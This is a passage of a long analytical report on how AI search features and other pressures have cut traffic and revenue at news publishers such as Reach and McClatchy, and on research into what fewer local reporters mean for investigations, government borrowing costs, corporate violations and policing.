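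Traffic has fallen further at the biggest American news sites than across Chartbeat's network as a whole. Visits to the top 50 fell by 37 per cent between July 2024 and July 2026, according to an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette, summarised in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). CNN's visits from search fell by 61 per cent. Starting in July 2024 makes the declines look larger, because a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race that month. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) also starts from a peak, in the election month of November 2024, and shows a fall of 30 per cent by August 2026.

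The most dramatic figures usually describe the worst cases. The owner of the Daily Mail told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Digiday describes a similar fall, from 5.1 to 0.6 per cent, on a lifestyle publisher's page about how to get rid of an insect, a question that an AI Overview can answer completely.

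### What a fall in visits did to Reach's revenue

Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, publishes the Mirror, the Express and about 100 local titles. Tobitt's *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Google referrals fell by 55 per cent from a year earlier and page views by 40 per cent. Digital revenue fell much less, from £61.1 million to £54.2 million, according to the company's statement in InPublishing's *Reach announces half year results* (2026). PPC Land (2026) puts that fall at 11.4 per cent.

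The main reason is that page views directly affect only about a third of Reach's digital revenue, the part that comes from automatically sold advertising. The rest includes campaigns that advertisers buy directly from Reach, income from social platforms, and subscriptions. Many of these depend on a large audience in the long run, but they don't shrink immediately when fewer readers click.

Reach also says that its revenue per thousand page views rose by 49 per cent, but much of that rise may come from dividing revenue that doesn't depend on page views by a smaller number of views. For example, if a third of digital revenue depended on page views and fell by 40 per cent along with them, while the other two-thirds stayed the same, total digital revenue would fall to 87 per cent of its old level and page views to 60 per cent. Revenue per page view would then rise by 44 per cent, even though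 no page earned more from its advertisements.

The half-year figure may understate the eventual loss. Reach's digital revenue was down 8.1 per cent in the first quarter and 14.5 per cent in the second, even though page views had steadied by then. Its chief executive, Piers North, said the company has to assume the lost referrals are "unlikely to recover".

Print still brings in about three-quarters of Reach's revenue. Print revenue fell by £16.1 million, more than twice the £6.9 million fall in digital revenue, so even if Google caused the whole digital decline, it would account for less than a third of the revenue Reach lost. An online-only publisher would have no print income to cushion a fall in digital revenue, though it would also have no print decline.

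Other publishers' results vary just as much. Condé Nast, which owns Vogue and The New Yorker, increased its revenue in 2025 even though the share of its visits that came from search had fallen from more than half to a quarter, according to PPC Land. It relied on subscriptions, events and licensing. In May 2026, the British publisher Future reported a 67 per cent fall in profit as its search traffic declined.

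### What else could explain the larger losses

Overviews alone are unlikely to account for a 55 per cent fall in Google's referrals. Even if Google had shown no Overviews in early 2025 and one on every search in early 2026, the experiment's estimate implies a fall of about 40 per cent. In reality Google was already showing them in early 2025, so a comparison with that period captures only their growth. Pew found Overviews on 18 per cent of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on 42 per cent the following January. With a loss of 38 per cent on each affected search, that increase would reduce search clicks by about 10 per cent:

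1 − (1 − 0.42 × 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.18 × 0.38) ≈ 0.10

This estimate is rough because the two studies used different people and methods. But it is far below the 34 and 40 per cent falls in Chartbeat's data, so something else must have contributed.

Other forms of AI may explain some of the rest. Google launched AI Mode in Britain on 28 July 2025, between the two half-years that Reach compares. In the experiment, AI Mode users made 44 per cent fewer clicks than people who used Google without Overviews. Chatbots may also have replaced some searches altogether. PPC Land cites a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries in which 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news. If they searched less as a result, publishers would get fewer referrals, but an experiment on people who still use Google would not measure that loss.

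Google also changes how it ranks pages. Quartr's software-generated *Reach (RCH) H1 2025 earnings summary* says that one such change, a core update, affected Reach's referrals in July 2025. The later fall looks steeper because the year before had been good and Reach's *Half Year Results* (2025) announced continued growth in its digital audience.

Reach's own decisions may have contributed. It began putting some articles behind paywalls in November 2025 and had cut editorial jobs that year, leaving fewer people to write articles for Google to link to. If the drop in Google referrals was the only cause of the 40 per cent fall in page views, those referrals must previously have produced about 73 per cent of all page views (40 ÷ 55), including any further pages those visitors read. Unless Reach depended on Google to that extraordinary degree, it was also losing other readers.

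News sites had lost traffic because of changes on other platforms before AI search. Reach's *Interim Results* (2023) blamed a decline in page views on Facebook, which had begun to show its users less news.

The cause of the loss matters for investigative reporting as a whole. When Google ranks one newspaper lower and another higher, the second gains readers and income and may spend some of the money on investigations, but no newsroom gets the visit when an AI answer satisfies the reader. Reach's accounts combine both kinds of loss, so they cannot show how much money has left journalism.

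## Whether lost revenue becomes lost investigations

Editors who have to save money can drop a sports page, leave a vacancy unfilled or break up the investigative team. The recent fall in traffic doesn't clearly show which they choose, because many newspapers were also losing print advertising and changing owners. The spread of Craigslist, which carries small ads mostly for free, gives clearer evidence because it took money from newspapers in some places years before it reached others, and changed little else about their business.

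### What newspapers cut when Craigslist arrived

Craigslist started in 1995 as a service for San Francisco and its surroundings. It added local sites in other parts of the country from 2000, beginning with big cities such as Boston and Chicago. It covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) uses this gradual expansion as a natural experiment. It compares how newspapers changed after a local Craigslist opened with how newspapers changed over the same years in counties that did not yet have one.

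Classified ads brought in 40 per cent of US newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000, or about a third of their income from advertising and circulation together. Craigslist competed with newspapers only for those ads, since it carried no news or display ads (the larger kind that shops and car makers buy). Its founder, Craig Newmark, cared little about profit, and most of the local sites earned none, so the company had no obvious reason to pick towns where newspapers were already weak. When the economists allowed for population and the quality of local internet service, they found no relation between the date Craigslist arrived and the characteristics of the local papers.

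The staff data cover more than 1,500 newspapers. After Craigslist arrived, newspapers cut about 1.2 jobs each on average, or 6 per cent. Those that had employed a classified-ads manager, a sign that they depended on such ads, cut 14 per cent. Neither the number of newspapers nor the number of pages they printed changed measurably, so the remaining staff probably had more work each. Editors who covered politics lost their jobs disproportionately, while those who covered sport and entertainment were largely unaffected.

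The economists also searched the articles of more than 800 newspapers for the names of local members of Congress and candidates for office. Mentions of them fell by around 30 per cent after Craigslist arrived, but mentions of national party leaders did not fall. The economists used a topic model, a program that sorts articles by subject based on the words in them, to analyse two million articles. They found that the papers published less about politics, but no less about sport, entertainment or crime.

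Circulation then dropped, mostly among people likely to be interested in news. They did not replace the newspaper with more online news, television or radio. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, an earlier study of Craigslist by Seamans and Zhu (2014), found that the affected papers raised their subscription prices, which could have driven readers away regardless of coverage. Djourelova and colleagues found no significant price rise in their own data, so they put more weight on thinner coverage as the cause. People were as likely to vote as before, but less likely to split their votes between parties in elections held on the same day, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. One explanation is that people who know little about a local politician vote by party.

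The gap between 6 per cent and 30 per cent is worrying for anyone trying to forecast the effect of AI. Newsroom jobs have tended to fall less than revenue, but coverage of local politicians fell much more than jobs did. A forecast that political reporting would shrink in line with the newsroom would have been far too optimistic.

The study doesn't measure investigations, though. An article that mentions a member of Congress could be an exposé or a report of a routine vote, and an editor who handles politics may never have run an investigation.

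Craigslist left newspapers with less to spend but did not change how much readers valued each kind of story. AI search also changes that value, because AI answers replace a match result or a list of opening times more easily than a long investigation. This could help investigative reporting, since an editor who protected the sports desk in 2005 might have less reason to protect it now. The Craigslist result is therefore good evidence of the effect of lost income, but much weaker evidence of what happens when cheap, popular content also stops paying for itself.

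### What investment owners cut

Some newspapers shrink because a new owner wants them smaller. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, often borrowing heavily as well, and usually aim to sell them later at a profit. Ewens, Gupta and Howell (2022) found in *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* that such firms kept newspapers in business and increased their digital circulation. But the newspapers employed fewer reporters and editors and carried less news about local government, and participation in local elections declined.

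*The New News Barons* looks at investment owners more broadly, including hedge funds, and focuses on the number of reporters and editors. It uses staff lists for 211 major newspapers from 2005 to 2022, taken from more than 13,000 pages of media directories. A purchase by an investment owner reduced a newsroom by nine reporters and editors compared with papers under other ownership. That is 14 per cent of the average staff, the same proportion that the papers most dependent on classified ads lost because of Craigslist's arrival. Political reporters were again among the hardest hit, along with general reporters, who cover whatever comes up.

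Investment firms may buy papers that were already heading for cuts, so their ownership may not explain all of the 14 per cent. Even so, anyone who blames AI for layoffs at a chain owned by a hedge fund has to explain why they would not have happened without AI.

Ownership also affects how much of the loss closure counts capture. Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025) reports that small independent papers were closing at an alarming pace compared with those owned by large investment companies. Closure counts therefore miss much of the damage at the big chains, where a paper can lose half its reporters and still publish every day.

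### Closures and job cuts in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Northwestern University's Medill School found 238 US counties without a locally based news source, 26 more than a year earlier and the largest annual rise in at least five years. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, 30 of them in Illinois. A 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois now has essentially no local journalism.

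The number of counties without news rose much faster than the number of closures. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) reports 136 closures the previous year, or about 2.6 a week, and seven more counties without news. If the new count covers all 14 months from July to August, its 170 closures come to only slightly more, about 2.8 a week. But in 2025 another 1,524 counties had just one news source left, so a closure now often leaves readers with none, where once they would have had a second paper.

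Most of the causes that the Local News Initiative describes have little to do with AI. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18 per cent in a year, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5 per cent in 2026, largely because of weak print advertising and slower growth in digital income. AI search may have contributed to that slowdown. Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) mentions a 50 per cent drop in digital traffic to local newspapers' sites. But a small weekly that depends on print advertising can go out of business even if its web traffic holds steady.

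Probably few of the papers that closed had an investigative team, since all 30 in Illinois were small or medium-sized. But their reporters attended meetings and heard complaints, and many investigations begin that way. Connecticut's towing story, for instance, came partly from what renters were telling a housing reporter. The nearest regional daily can't easily fill the gap. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. "They just can't cover much, you know?" Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told the Initiative.

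Large publishers have cut jobs too. Reach, whose page views fell by 40 per cent in the first half of 2026, announced in September that it would cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60 new ones. *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a memo in which the chief content officer, David Higgerson, says the new roles should bring in digital revenue, "particularly in subscriptions and in longer-form video", and improve the company's reputation through "well-read journalism which creates loyalty". That description could cover investigations, but also other work such as football columns. Reach will also close three local websites, and it plans to judge its work by how long readers stay instead of how many pages they open. This change should favour longer, original articles, but Reach will have far fewer people to write them.

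Press Gazette's running list of journalism job cuts in the UK and the US records about 6,000 in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*). The count therefore fell while Google was introducing and expanding AI Overviews. This is some evidence against the view that AI search was already the main cause of job losses, but it is not conclusive, because publishers often take a year or more to respond to falling income, a smaller workforce has fewer jobs to cut, and the list does not subtract new hires.

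The list for 2026, as it stood in June, includes several organisations with strong investigative records:

| Organisation | Cuts announced by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| BBC | About 2,000 jobs, or one in ten |
| Washington Post | Hundreds of jobs, one-third of staff across the business |
| CBS News | About 66 jobs, or 6 per cent |
| Associated Press | 60 editorial staff, through buyouts and layoffs |
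| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | About 50 jobs, or 15 per cent |

The Associated Press won its Pulitzer that same year for the surveillance investigation, and the Atlanta paper is the one that examined 100,000 disciplinary records of doctors. But these totals cover whole organisations and don't separate investigative reporters from camera operators or advertising staff. The BBC's cuts are the largest, but British households pay for most of its work through a licence fee, so lost clicks can't be the direct cause.

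Later announcements mention AI more openly. In October 2026 the Telegraph said it would cut up to 100 jobs as part of its ambition to become a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*, 2026). The same month, the free newspaper Metro proposed cutting about 60 jobs to get "back on a sustainable footing" (Tobitt, *Metro proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online*, 2026). A company that presents layoffs as a move towards AI may be describing a real saving, or it may not want to admit that it has run short of money.

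Some publishers are hiring. The Guardian, which asks its readers for contributions, plans to create about 55 jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia, some of them editorial (Tobitt, *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*, 2026).

### McClatchy's layoffs and its plan for AI

McClatchy, an American company with 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, shows how hard it is to identify a single cause. Its papers include the Miami Herald, which broke the Epstein story. On 10 September 2026 it began laying off more than 90 journalists at the Herald, The Kansas City Star and more than a dozen other outlets. Patton (2026) reports in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* that some papers lost as much as 30 per cent of their staff that day.

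McClatchy laid off 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a newsroom of nine, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In Tacoma, Washington, the company cut the reporter who covered city hall and local schools. The Tri-City Herald, elsewhere in the state, lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter. Perhaps none of these journalists worked on an investigative team, but a paper without a city hall reporter is less likely to notice that a contract looks odd.

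Greg Farmer, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff in an email that the company would invest in journalism that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate", and he listed investigation among its strengths. People who expect original reporting to gain value would advise something similar. An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI and blamed "business performance in some areas".

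Two months later, however, the executives told staff at an off-the-record meeting on 6 November that local journalism, which had long supported the company, was no longer a viable business model. They said that the number of paying digital subscribers had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and the number of unique visitors (separate people or devices that visit a site) by 39 per cent. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026), a Nieman Lab article, draws on a recording of the meeting.

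Their answer is Project Catalyst, which would put AI agents into the company's daily work. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". McClatchy is also launching four websites, about true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, with AI-generated articles and sponsored content. They use technology from Trend Hunter, a company McClatchy bought in 2024 that uses AI to study consumer trends. Kristine Sherred, a reporter in Tacoma who chairs the journalists' union in Washington State, said she and her colleagues wondered "why we were even invited".

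McClatchy was already using AI to rewrite its reporters' stories at different lengths. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites an estimate from the detection company Originality.ai that AI may have generated up to 20 per cent of the articles McClatchy's papers published in recent months, though such detectors are imprecise. In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026), Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, says AI has "been part of the plan for quite some time".

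The anonymous statement about the layoffs may well be true in the sense that no AI program took over the work of Tacoma's city hall reporter, but it leaves open whether AI search helped to cause the poor business performance. The loss of 39 per cent of visitors suggests that AI search did contribute, though, as at Reach, the spread of Overviews can explain only a small part of such a large fall.

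McClatchy had begun cutting before most of that loss. It closed its Washington bureau and its real-time news operation in November 2025, according to the newsletter Status. Subscribers who want news may then have found less to pay for, much as newspapers lost their more news-minded readers after Craigslist arrived. What's New in Publishing reports that before the September layoffs, the company defended its record by saying it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier. The layoffs cut more than 70 journalists.

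McClatchy, which the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought in 2020, still carries heavy debt. Abu-Fadel reports that Joe Settineri, McClatchy's chief financial officer, told the meeting that debt payments already use up much of the company's profit. He compared the debt to a mortgage that a family has to pay off to keep its home.

Debt of this kind makes a newsroom much more vulnerable to a modest loss of revenue. An imaginary chain might have revenue of $100 million, running costs of $85 million and debt payments of $12 million. If revenue falls by 5 per cent, the chain has $10 million left after running costs, which is $2 million less than it needs for its debt payments. If each journalist costs $80,000, it would have to lay off 25 to close the gap. Without the debt, its profit would fall from $15 million to $10 million and it could keep everyone. A small loss of readers to AI search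 could therefore trigger large cuts at an indebted company, with both the AI and the debt contributing.

McClatchy's plans are also evidence against the hope that publishers will respond to AI by investing in original reporting. Its chief executive, Tony Hunter, said the market would keep rewarding credible content. But a company that needs cash soon has good reason to prefer a cheap website about camping to an investigation that may take two years and earn very little.

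### New and nonprofit newsrooms

While chains shrink, other people are starting newsrooms. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) describes 287 local startups, some nonprofits and some businesses, that Medill identified between 2022 and 2026. The 75 that appeared in the past year replace fewer than half of the 170 newspapers that closed, and What Works noted in 2025 that rural areas, where many news deserts are, were lagging behind.

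After the closures in southern Illinois, the Illinois Press Foundation received a $100,000 grant to start Southern Illinois Source with a university journalism school. The project launched in October 2026, and students, freelancers and others are to produce regional stories, including some that hold officials to account, for outlets across the state. The grant is less than half of what the News & Observer spent on its probation series alone. It can pay for useful reporting in places that had none, but it would not cover many long investigations.

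A nonprofit may still produce more investigations per journalist than a newspaper does, because it doesn't have to cover sports. CT Mirror, which has a newsroom of 20, won a Pulitzer in competition with much larger newsrooms, though it had ProPublica's help. If investigative work is moving from newspapers to nonprofits, a count of newspaper jobs will exaggerate how much of that work is being lost.

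### Counting investigations

Jobs and closures are only indirect evidence. Counting the investigations themselves would be better, but it is difficult because each one reveals something new, so no fixed list of subjects or phrases will find them all. Turkel, Saha and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognise them. They describe it in *Measuring Investigative Journalism in Local Newspapers*, a draft of a paper that appeared in PNAS the same year.

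The researchers collected 5.9 million articles published between 2010 and 2020 by 50 American newspapers and news sites with a history of investigative work. They trained a neural network on 562 investigative articles from 2010 to 2017 that had won or been runner-up for a journalism award, entered IRE's contest or appeared in a newsletter of the best local investigations. The network then estimated the probability that any other article was investigative. It used the article's vocabulary, including terms common in investigations, such as references to audits, court cases and the Freedom of Information Act. It also took into account whether other articles in the same newspaper took up the subject over the following month, since an important revelation tends to produce more coverage.

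They tested it on 409,233 articles from 2019, none of which had been used to train it. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it found 80 of the 119 known investigations, about two-thirds, and flagged 4,218 other articles. Many of those were probably investigations that had won no prizes. The researchers looked at the months in which four newspapers had the most flagged articles and found mostly genuine investigative work, including 48 articles on sexual abuse in the Catholic diocese of Buffalo.

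The results surprised the researchers. Investigative output rose slowly for most of the decade, even as American newspapers cut newsroom staff. It then dropped sharply from 2019, soon after a wave of layoffs. At the 28 papers in large metropolitan areas, the combined monthly total had been growing by about 0.85 articles each month, but then began falling by 7.7 each month. Output also declined at the 20 papers in smaller areas. ProPublica and the Center for Public Integrity, the two national nonprofits in the sample, showed no clear change.

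Large cuts seem to have done more harm than small ones. In 2018 the owner of the Austin American-Statesman offered buyouts to all of the paper's employees, who numbered more than 200, and its investigative output then fell steeply. Smaller layoffs at the Florida Times-Union, mainly of part-time staff, made no noticeable difference. A change of owner by itself made no noticeable difference either. Eight papers in the sample passed to investment firms and afterwards published an average of 0.22 fewer investigative articles a month, but the margin of uncertainty was more than twice that size.

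This seems to conflict with the studies that found less political coverage after Craigslist arrived or an investment firm took over. The most likely explanation is that editors cut routine reporting first and protect the work that wins prizes for as long as they can. The 50 outlets were also chosen for their investigative record, so they may have protected investigations more than an ordinary paper would. If editors do protect investigations this way, the number published can stay steady for years while a newsroom shrinks, then fall quickly once only investigative reporters are left to cut. A steady count during the first years of AI search would therefore be weak evidence that investigations will not decline later.

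The drop could be a measurement error, because the network was trained on articles published up to 2017 and may have become worse at recognising investigations as the subjects in the news changed. But the same scoring showed no decline at the two national nonprofits, so measurement error is less likely to explain the whole drop.

The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Prize entries continue past that date but are a poor substitute, because a newsroom that used to produce five good investigations and now produces one can still enter its best. Press Gazette's totals and Medill's counts are recent, but they measure jobs and outlets. No data series yet shows that AI has caused a fall in investigative reporting.

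Even an updated version of the measure could easily miss a moderate fall in investigations. The network flagged about 4,300 articles in 2019, but newspapers often publish an investigation as a series. If each investigation produced ten articles on average, those articles came from about 430 investigations. Chance alone would then typically change the number of investigations by about 29 from one year to the next (√(2 × 430) ≈ 29), or 7 per cent. A site that gets 30 per cent of its visits from search might lose 5 per cent of all its visits to Overviews. If investigations also fell by 5 per cent, the annual totals for these 50 outlets would probably not show it.

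## What happens to governments and companies when reporters disappear

Because nobody can list the investigations that newspapers would have published with more staff, researchers can instead compare how officials and companies behave in places that lost reporters and places that kept them. *Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) recounts the case of Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 residents, whose small newspaper shut down in the late 1990s. By 2010 the town manager, Robert Rizzo, was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993. A local activist said that many residents had tried and failed to interest the media. Then the Los Angeles Times investigated the salaries, and two months later prosecutors charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million.

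Rizzo's raises began while Bell still had a newspaper, so his case can't show that a surviving newspaper would have stopped him. Testing whether local newspapers prevent such conduct requires comparing many places.

### Members of Congress whom few reporters cover

Newspaper markets and congressional districts often don't match. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) measures how closely they match with a score between 0 and 1, called congruence. For each newspaper sold in a district, Snyder and Strömberg multiplied its share of the district's newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live there, then added up the results. If one newspaper sells every copy in a district and 90 per cent of its readers live there, the score is 0.9. If the district gets all its news from a big-city paper with readers spread evenly over ten districts, the score is 0.1.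 The big-city paper's editor has ten representatives to cover, and so has little reason to write about any one of them.

Voters in poorly matched districts are less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate that person. Their representatives testify less often at congressional hearings and are more likely to vote with their party, and their districts receive less federal money.

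This comparison doesn't depend on newspapers closing, which often happens in places with other problems. But it assumes that well-matched districts resemble the others in every other way that matters. A district built around a single town might have a stronger sense of community, and its representative might work harder for that reason. The study also measures representatives' effort, such as whether they attend hearings, rather than whether they break the law.

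### What lenders charge when a newspaper closes

American towns, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and lenders charge more interest if they think a government may waste the money. Gao and colleagues studied 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015. Interest on bonds issued at least three years after the loss was 5.5 basis points higher than on bonds from other counties in the same state and year, after adjusting for credit ratings, population and income. The difference was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project such as a hospital.

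A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 5.5 basis points would raise an interest rate from 4 per cent to 4.055 per cent. People sometimes misquote the result as 5.5 per cent, which makes it look enormous. On a bond issue of $100 million, the extra interest is

$100 million × 0.00055 = $55,000 a year

or $550,000 over ten years. An actual rise of 5.5 percentage points would cost $5.5 million a year. The paper's own headline figure, $650,000 per issue, assumes a $65 million issue, ten years and a rise of ten basis points, which is close to the result for revenue bonds. With the average rise of 5.5 basis points, it would be about $360,000.

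If a reporter costs $80,000 a year, the extra interest on one $100 million bond issue would pay for about two-thirds of a reporter, and a county whose local governments had $145 million of debt at the higher rate would lose enough to pay for one. But the study measured the loss of a daily newspaper. Replacing a newsroom of ten would cost $800,000 a year, which the interest alone would justify only if the county's local governments had nearly $1.5 billion of such debt. The extra interest also builds up slowly, because bonds sold before the closure keep their old rate.

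In addition to the borrowing costs, the government's share of all wages in a county rose by 1.3 percentage points after a newspaper closed, which is worth $1.4 million in the median county. Some of those wages may have paid for useful services, so the increase is not necessarily all waste.

Newspapers may close because the local economy is failing, which would also worry lenders. The economists tested this by comparing interest on revenue bonds in each county that lost a newspaper with interest in a neighbouring county of similar population that had kept its newspaper. Interest was 7.3 basis points higher in the counties with closures. Closures had no significant effect in counties that had more than three newspapers, though a failing economy should have raised interest there too.

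They also used the spread of Craigslist to isolate closures unrelated to local conditions, and found a rise of four to six basis points. This method assumes that Craigslist affected bonds only by closing newspapers. Djourelova and colleagues found that it also reduced political coverage at papers that survived, so some of the rise may come from smaller newsrooms rather than closures.

Higher interest does not prove that officials behaved worse, because lenders also charge more when they know less about a borrower. After a newspaper closure, the prices that investors paid for the same bond varied about 5 per cent more, which is consistent with investors knowing less. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, a national estimate by the campaign group Rebuild Local News, builds on this study and has the same uncertainties.

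### Violations and pollution at local plants

Local newspapers may not restrain companies, because they depend on local firms for advertising and their readers may work for those firms. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that local media played down DuPont's pollution with a toxic chemical in an area where it was by far the largest employer.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that companies broke more rules after a local daily newspaper closed. The study used records of 26,450 violations, most of them breaches of workplace safety rules, at 10,647 facilities of listed companies. Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily newspapers closed in counties containing 1,357 of these facilities. In the three years after a closure, violations at those facilities rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent compared with facilities elsewhere in the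 same state.

The gap between the two percentages suggests that offences became much more serious, but it may come from the way the study measured them. Most facilities have no violation in a typical year. To keep those zeros in the data, Heese and colleagues added one to each number and took its natural logarithm. A facility that goes from no violations to one then adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the first measure. If it pays the median penalty of about $15,000, it adds 9.6 to the second. Suppose that after a closure 1.6 more facilities in every hundred had one such violation each year:

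0.016 × 0.69 ≈ 0.011 and 0.016 × 9.6 ≈ 0.154

These are almost exactly the published 1.1 and 15.2 per cent, so both could describe the same modest change. The average was 16 violations per hundred facilities a year, so 1.6 more is a 10 per cent rise. The paper also estimates that each closure added about $1.2 million in penalties over three years. But a few huge cases dominate the average penalty. If each extra violation drew only the median penalty, the 41 facilities affected by a typical closure would together pay about $10,000 more a year.

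The effect was concentrated among larger companies, companies that local papers had covered most, and companies in counties with only one newspaper. We would expect this pattern if newspapers had been restraining companies, whereas a general decline in the local economy should have affected obscure companies too.

Pollution also rises after newspapers close. Heese and colleagues compared 862 facilities, some near a closed newspaper and some not, and found that closures raised toxic releases by 18.3 per cent. Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness*, compared plants near a closed newspaper with the same company's plants in other counties, and found that emissions rose by 10 per cent. The plants released more toxins per unit of output and did not produce more goods. This comparison rules out a company-wide policy change as the cause, but a company might have moved its dirtiest work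 to places where it expected less attention, in which case national emissions would have risen by less than 10 per cent.

An older study supports the link without relying on closures. *Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) found that plants with more newspapers headquartered nearby emitted less, and that newspapers were more likely to report the emissions of nearby plants.

Studies disagree about how newspaper closures affect what companies disclose. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record after a local newspaper closed. But Min Kim and Roger White found that companies did not become less open with investors after closures, according to *Extra, extra* in W. P. Carey magazine. Both results could be right, since investors can sell their shares if a company withholds financial figures, while people who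 live near its plants have much less power over it.

### Why detected wrongdoing can fall while actual wrongdoing rises

Court and agency records count only the offences that somebody discovered. A newspaper affects that number in two opposite ways, because it discourages offences and also helps to expose them. In this invented example, a closure raises the number of offences from 100 to 120 and makes each one harder to detect:

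| | Offences committed | Chance of detection | Offences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper open | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Closed, but police and agencies find most cases themselves | 120 | 45% | 54 |
| Closed, and the authorities relied on its reporting | 120 | 35% | 42 |

In the last case, records would show a fall of 16 per cent even though offences had risen by 20 per cent. The rise in violations that Heese and colleagues found is therefore probably an underestimate, unless inspectors looked harder after newspapers closed. The researchers checked the federal workplace safety agency's inspections and found no significant change.

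*No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2023) examined federal corruption charges in 90 court districts from 1996 to 2018. After one of 65 major daily newspapers closed, the number of corruption cases per resident in its district rose by 7.3 per cent compared with districts that had no closure. Drug cases did not rise, so prosecutors had apparently not become more aggressive in general. A similar comparison in Brazil also found a rise in corruption, though with more uncertainty.

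Matherly and Greenwood interpret the rise in cases as more corruption, but the timing doesn't fit this well. In a sample of cases, charges came roughly nine years on average after the first illegal act, yet cases were already increasing two years after a closure, so many of the early cases must concern schemes that began while the newspaper was still publishing. The researchers also tested whether closures let worse candidates into office or removed a check on sitting officials, and found no evidence for either. They also define corruption broadly, including types of fraud and embezzlement that private citizens commit too.

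*How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark* (Usher and Kim-Leffingwell, 2024) compared prosecutions of public officials from 2003 to 2019 with newspapers' staff and circulation, rather than closures. It found no significant relation between newspaper jobs and prosecutions. Prosecutions did rise after a nonprofit news outlet opened, which is consistent with its reporters helping to expose offences.

So one study treats more prosecutions as a sign that corruption has grown, while in the other they may mean that more of it was detected. The null result for jobs could mean that newspapers make no difference, or that weaker deterrence and weaker detection cancel each other out. Prosecution counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Emissions and interest rates are better evidence because they can change without anyone catching an offender. But American plants report their own toxic releases, and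 some may understate them when they expect nobody to check.

Police can also change the records. *Case Cleared*, an investigation of how American police close rape cases, found dozens of agencies that made cases look solved without an arrest. Police in Austin, Texas, said they had cleared 51 per cent of rape cases in 2016 but had arrested suspects in only 17 per cent (Online Journalism Awards, *Case Cleared*). Scripps (2019) reports that a Virginia police department then reviewed its "unfounded" cases, in which officers don't believe the victim or don't believe that a crime occurred, and found that it had misclassified some.

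*As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) summarises a study by Joshua Khavis, Hoon Ki Ha and Jesse Norris, who compared counties that lost a newspaper with nearby counties that did not. In the counties that lost one, overall crime and death rates stayed the same, but police classed significantly more rape cases as unfounded, and officials attributed more deaths to suicide and fewer to homicide. Someone who looked only at the official figures would think these places had become less violent. The researchers compared totals rather than reinvestigating individual deaths, so they can't say which ones officials got wrong. Checking police practice may also get harder because, according to Scripps, the FBI's new reporting system no longer tracks unfounded cases.

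### From closed newspapers to thinner ones

Most of these studies examine newspapers that closed, usually in American towns and before 2020. AI is more likely to reduce a newspaper's income than to close it, and the newspaper may then lose its city hall reporter but keep its website and football coverage. Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025) expect overstretched newsrooms to cover local government less aggressively, but how much that changes officials' behaviour is much less certain.

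The evidence is mixed on whether cutting back a newspaper has the same effect as closing it. Heese and colleagues found a smaller effect on companies when they included mergers, moves online and cuts from daily to weekly publication along with full closures. But about half of the newspapers that dropped out of Gao and colleagues' data had only cut back to fewer than four issues a week. Excluding them did not significantly change the results, so lenders may react to a weakened newspaper much as they do to a closed one.

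Usher and Kim-Leffingwell come closest to the situation AI may create, because they measured jobs. They found no significant relation. Snyder and Strömberg, who also studied newspapers that were still publishing, found that the amount of coverage mattered.

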